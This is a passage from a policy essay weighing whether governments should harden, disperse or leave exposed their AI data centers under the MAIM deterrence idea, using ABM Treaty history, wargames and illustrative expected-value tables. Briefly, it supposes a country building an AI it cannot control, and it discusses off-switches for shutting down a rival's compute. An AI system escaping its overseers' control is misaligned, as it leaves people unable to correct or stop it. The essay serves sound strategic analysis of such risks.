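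The drawback is that the attacker would be striking an underground site before it held any chips, perhaps years before anyone could build a superintelligence. The owner would lose some construction work and time, and could start again elsewhere with a much stronger reason to build deep underground. Iraq and Iran both responded to attacks by hiding or burying more of their nuclear work.

### An agreement not to fortify

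Hendrycks and his co-authors would rather both sides agree in advance, through "formal understandings," not to fortify their AI compute. Their precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend two areas each, with up to 100 interceptors per area. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one area each. With most cities open to retaliation, neither side needed to build more missiles to get through the other's defenses.

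In 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, told Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin that missile defenses would drive an arms race. Kosygin was indignant because he thought defending one's own people was obviously moral. Five years later, his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Rivals can therefore come to share the counterintuitive idea that protection is dangerous, but this may take longer than an AI race allows.

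The comparison works fairly well for verification. The treaty restricted large radars, which take years to build and are impossible to hide. American satellites spotted a forbidden one near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, before it could operate, and the Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989. An underground gigawatt site would also be hard to hide, since it needs cooling equipment and power lines on the surface.

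The comparison works less well in other respects. The superpowers gave up missile defenses that barely worked, and the United States shut its only site within months of completing it. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, observes that cities stayed vulnerable far more because of the laws of physics than because Americans wanted them to be. Protection for data centers works at least partly, so governments that agreed to forgo it would be giving up something useful. The treaty also let both countries protect their weapons. The American site guarded missile silos in North Dakota, and either side could harden its silos or hide its submarines.

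Ownership is another problem, because private companies own most American compute and have their own reasons to want it safe, whereas the parties to the ABM Treaty owned all the interceptors. Mueller doubts it would be easy to make the American AI ecosystem vulnerable enough to reassure anyone, given its scale, redundancy and number of firms.

The supporter who commented under Wildeford and Delaney's essay recognizes that exposed buildings aren't enough to keep states mutually vulnerable. States might also have to keep their compute centralized and disclose how much they have, where it is and what it is being used for. Inspectors would need to count the chips very accurately. In the 2025 example, a tenth of American compute was enough to keep the leading laboratory's research going at about its old pace. If inspectors could account for only 90% of a country's chips, the missing tenth might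 be enough for the country to continue its research after an attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches. If these worked, a state could bury its data centers to protect them from missiles without escaping MAIM, because its rival could still shut them down. But the owner controls the building and could try to disconnect the switch, and a hacker who gained access to the switch could shut down the country's AI.

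A state might also withdraw from an agreement. The United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 and left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. Burying a frontier data center would take longer than six months, so rivals would have more warning if a state left an agreement on burial. Copying models to secret sites and moving air defenses into place would take much less time.

### Hardening by threat

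The same supporter's "effective hardening" would protect data centers by threatening all-out retaliation for any maiming attack, without physically changing the facilities. The commenter can imagine rivals treating such a threat as an act of war once AI matters enough in world politics, though that would reverse today's norms.

The policy's main attraction is speed. A president could announce it in an afternoon, and there would be no construction site for a rival to attack. It would also cover every data center in the country, including future ones.

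The threat of retaliation is weakest against small attacks. Mueller thinks American nuclear and conventional forces may already do much to discourage a large strike, because crippling American AI would take more than "a few low-casualty pinpricks". He also thinks some attacks are too small or ambiguous to risk a nuclear response. Effective hardening may therefore add little deterrence against missile campaigns, which existing forces may already discourage, and few rivals would believe a threat of nuclear retaliation for a corrupted training run.

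Governments can make such threats more believable, but the methods are unattractive. Mueller mentions placing the assets near civilians, so that an attack would look more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend remote sites instead, to keep casualties down. Mueller's most extreme case is automatic retaliation, the idea behind the strategist Herman Kahn's doomsday machine. This would be especially reckless with data centers, because sabotage can look like an ordinary fault, so an automatic system might start a war over a bad software update.

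Retaliating only against the attacker's own AI may not be enough to deter an attack either. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own weaker AI program to destroy the leader's stronger one. To deter such a state, the leader would have to threaten things it values more than its data centers, much like the threats at the top of MAIM's own escalation ladder.

### The case for compute that survives

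Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing so that it never falls far enough behind to become desperate, and make both its AI infrastructure and the wider society more resilient. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to achieve much, so his proposal relies mostly on resilience.

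Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is similar at its core. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most important tasks.) They would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, so that the United States could get through the transition to AGI safely whether or not it got there first. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review and a weak source, adds that the plan includes hardening, redundancy and dispersal, and rejects MAIM's preventive attacks. The reviewer doubts that the plan is "relatively low-cost", as Frelinger and Mueller describe it, and suspects that it would slow American research.

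Mueller explains in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that protecting an AI ecosystem need not frighten anyone, because most of the measures provide little offensive power, unlike tanks or bombers, which can be used for defense or attack. Once in place, these measures also work even if a rival doubts that a president would retaliate. The disadvantages are that the owner pays most of the cost in advance and an attacker can look for whatever the owner failed to protect.

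Mazarr wants the United States to reassure China by being open about its posture, which fits awkwardly with his proposal to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure. The United States could at least be open about what goes on inside a visible bunker, but not a secret site. Mueller makes the general point that nobody can maximize both "protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure". He therefore favors measures that threaten nobody, such as better ways to identify who was behind an attack.

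Mazarr's optimism also depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment at which one side could impose its will. In that case, a rival would have little reason to attack, and protecting data centers would remove much of the reason that remained. If recursive self-improvement instead took one country far ahead in a few months, protecting its data centers would protect what its rivals feared. Mazarr accepts that leaders who believed in a sudden jump might behave as MAIM predicts, even if they were wrong.

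Resilience also doesn't address the risk that a country might lose control of its own AI. Hendrycks and Khoja want to stop a reckless recursion partly because of this risk, while Frelinger and Mueller say that Rideout is not meant to restrict the pace of progress. A country with perfectly protected data centers could avoid war and still build an AI it couldn't control, and no rival would be able to interfere. People who think this is likely have a reason to prefer exposed compute, even if it makes war somewhat more probable.

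### Missiles, cities and data centers

Both camps cite the Cold War as a precedent. Mazarr says MAIM inverts the logic of mutual assured destruction, which depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. Hendrycks and his co-authors point to the ABM Treaty, which kept populations exposed. Each is right about half of the history, because nuclear stability required both protected weapons and unprotected cities. The choice between their positions depends on whether a data center is more like the weapons or the cities.

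The case for protecting weapons goes back to Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND. His studies in the 1950s found that a surprise attack could destroy many American bombers on the ground at their overseas bases. In 1959 he argued that deterrence was therefore far from automatic. It depended on the force that would survive an enemy's first strike, and weapons that couldn't survive one might tempt an enemy to attack.

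Wohlstetter's argument applies only partly to compute. An attacker that destroyed the bombers could hope to escape retaliation, but one that destroyed every American data center would still face retaliation from American submarines. Protecting data centers therefore adds little to a nuclear power's ability to hit back. It would add more if the armed forces came to rely on AI for air defense or command, since losing the compute might then impair those functions. The argument would justify protecting the compute that runs those systems, which is probably a small share of the total.

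The political scientist Robert Jervis offered a more useful test in 1978, when he wrote about the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make others less safe. He thought the dilemma was worst when attackers had the advantage and nobody could tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Nuclear weapons reversed the usual labels, because what mattered was whether a system threatened the other side's ability to retaliate. A shield over one's own cities was therefore offensive, while a submarine whose missiles could hit cities but were too inaccurate to destroy silos was defensive.

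By this test, the effect of protecting chips depends on their use. If they run hospital software, banks or finished chatbots, protecting them doesn't make any other country less secure. If a country is using them to race toward AI that could neutralize a rival's nuclear forces, protecting them is like guarding a first-strike weapon while it is being built. But if James Fearon is right that even very advanced AI can't reliably disarm a well-hidden nuclear force, hardening compute is much more like hiding a submarine than building a missile shield, because the rival can still retaliate.

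Unfortunately, the same chips can do either job. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues' collection, say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and are deeply entangled. They propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI distinguishable, for example by running it on separate hardware. Governments could extend this idea by hardening the sites that serve customers and armed forces and leaving the largest research campuses exposed. RAND's design for highly secure data centers would suit this division, since its fixed software and tight restrictions would hamper research. However, a site that runs finished models can also run models that do AI research, so rivals would want to check what the models were doing.

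How rivals see compute can change. Today's data centers mostly look like an industry, and rivals have little reason to fear a fence or even a bunker around them. They would have more reason to fear the same bunker around a laboratory that had just handed its research over to AI. If a government is going to protect compute at all, this favors doing it early.

### The half-built bunker

A simple example shows why timing matters. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival's AI project will lead to a loss of 100, and that attacking would cost 20, including the risk of escalation. If the attack has a 90% chance of working, its expected value is

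0.3 × 0.9 × 100 − 20 = +7,

so attacking is slightly better than doing nothing. If protection cuts the chance of success to 50%, the value is

0.3 × 0.5 × 100 − 20 = −5,

and the government is better off leaving the project alone. Finished protection deters the attack.

While the data centers stay exposed, the attacker can wait, because an attack next year would also yield +7. Once the rival starts digging, the attacker must choose between +7 now and nothing later. Attacking breaks even when the chance of success is two-thirds. If construction takes three years and steadily lowers that chance from 90% to 50%, an attack stays worthwhile for the first 21 months. Finishing the same work in one year would shorten that period to seven months.

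The attacker may also learn something by waiting. Suppose that just before the danger arrives, it will find out for certain whether the project is a threat, and can still attack. It would then pay the 20 only in the 30% of cases where it needed to. The value of waiting depends on how well protected the rival will be by then:

| Protection by the time the attacker knows | Chance that an attack works | Value of waiting | Value of attacking now |
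|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | +21 | +7 |
| Moderate | 50% | +9 | +7 |
| Heavy | 20% | 0 | +7 |

With good intelligence, moderate protection no longer provokes an early attack, but heavy protection still does. This partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that sealing a project off completely is provocative, and their call for transparency. It also partly supports the RAND analysts, because a good deal of protection can be safe if the rival expects to see what is coming. Real intelligence would be much less reliable than assumed here, so the rival would gain less by waiting.

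The example so far assumes that the attacker's opinion of its rival stays the same. If the attacker sees the construction as a sign that its rival is seeking dominance, and raises its estimate of the danger from 30% to 50%, an attack becomes worth +25 before the protection is finished and +5 afterward. Protection that looks hostile enough can therefore fail to deter an attack even when it makes the compute harder to destroy.

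Effective hardening lowers the expected gain from an attack, while a threat of retaliation raises the expected cost. If the threat raises that cost from 20 to 30, an attack with an expected gain of 27 becomes unattractive at once (27 − 30 = −3), with no dangerous period of construction. A threatened loss of 1,000 would add the required 10 if the attacker thought it had a 1% chance of happening. A government could in principle issue the threat first and then harden its compute, although doing both would probably look more like preparation for a bid for dominance than doing either alone.

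The dangerous period may already be largely over for the United States. Its compute is spread over so many sites, and so far from China, that a conventional attack probably has much less than a two-thirds chance of stopping its AI. Mueller likewise thinks the size and diversity of American AI already make it hard to attack effectively. China has less compute and is within easier reach of American weapons, so it would gain more from protecting its compute, but it also has more reason to fear an attack while it builds that protection.

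### Ordinary reasons to spread out

Rivals can't infer much from dispersal, because companies have many commercial reasons for it. The most important is probably access to power. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) counts the American electricity supply among the main factors in the AI competition. A developer that can't get 5 gigawatts at one site may have to take 1 gigawatt at each of five, and limits on power are already pushing Meta to train across regions.

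Local opposition has a similar effect. When one town refuses a campus, the developer looks for another, and several small sites may attract less attention than a huge one. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns that a backlash against AI could bring broad bans on new data centers. Bans in some states would push construction into others or abroad, and a foreign observer might struggle to tell whether data centers were dispersed because of military planning or local opposition.

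Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, shows how much this matters. Suppose again that a rival starts with a 30% estimate that a country is making a bid for dominance. The other figures are invented:

| What the rival sees | Chance if the country is making a bid | Chance if it is not | Rival's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large underground data centers | 80% | 20% | 63% |
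| Compute spread over many sites | 90% | 80% | 33% |

Burial more than doubles the estimate because few companies would pay to bury compute without a security reason. Dispersal hardly changes the estimate. If either measure reduced an attack's chance of success to 50%, the attack would be worth about +12 against buried compute and −4 against dispersed compute. A government that wants protection without alarming anyone should therefore start with measures that companies might choose anyway, such as more sites and spare transformers.

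The same ambiguity helps a government that is preparing a bid for AI dominance, since it can disperse its chips and cite the limits of the power grid as the reason. Rivals that know this may come to distrust innocent dispersal as well. Burial, by contrast, could become weaker evidence of a country's intentions if drone attacks like those on Amazon's buildings in the Gulf led companies to build bunkers to satisfy insurers.

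Governments also misread signals that their senders think are clear. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team believed it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. One simulation proves little about AI, but it gives reason to doubt that Beijing would accept an American explanation for moving the data centers underground. The anonymous reviewer of Rideout likewise objects that China could take hardening as preparation for a breakout.

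### What games and governments suggest

Exercises suggest that beliefs about AI are the main source of danger. In October 2025, RAND's *Infinite Potential* reported on six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario, in which participants advising an American president learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. The more they believed that the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage, the more seriously they considered destabilizing responses. They often recommended looser energy rules, which would make it easier to build more data centers.

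Another RAND study, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, reaches a similar conclusion through analysis. It finds that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the changes to be fast and the lead to last. MAIM rests on roughly the same premises. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI would do for its armed forces, though he concedes that companies seeking investors have strong reasons to exaggerate.

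Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in a game called Intelligence Rising, governments that see themselves as falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". In RAND's game-theory models of the race, allowing preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable. This supports removing the option, but a model in which strikes are possible from the start doesn't show what happens while a country is still removing it. RAND also has a game called Breakwater but does not seem to have published any results from it.

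No government appears to have publicly endorsed MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium or Rideout. Mazarr sees little sign that Washington or Beijing thinks in MAIM's terms yet. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. By most accounts, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, rather than a sudden strategic defeat. If Mazarr is right, neither government has much reason to attack a half-built bunker now, and this would be a comparatively safe time to build one. Governments' security measures so far, such as the FBI's outreach to data center owners, are compatible with both MAIM and hardening, since Hendrycks and his co-authors also want to keep terrorists out.
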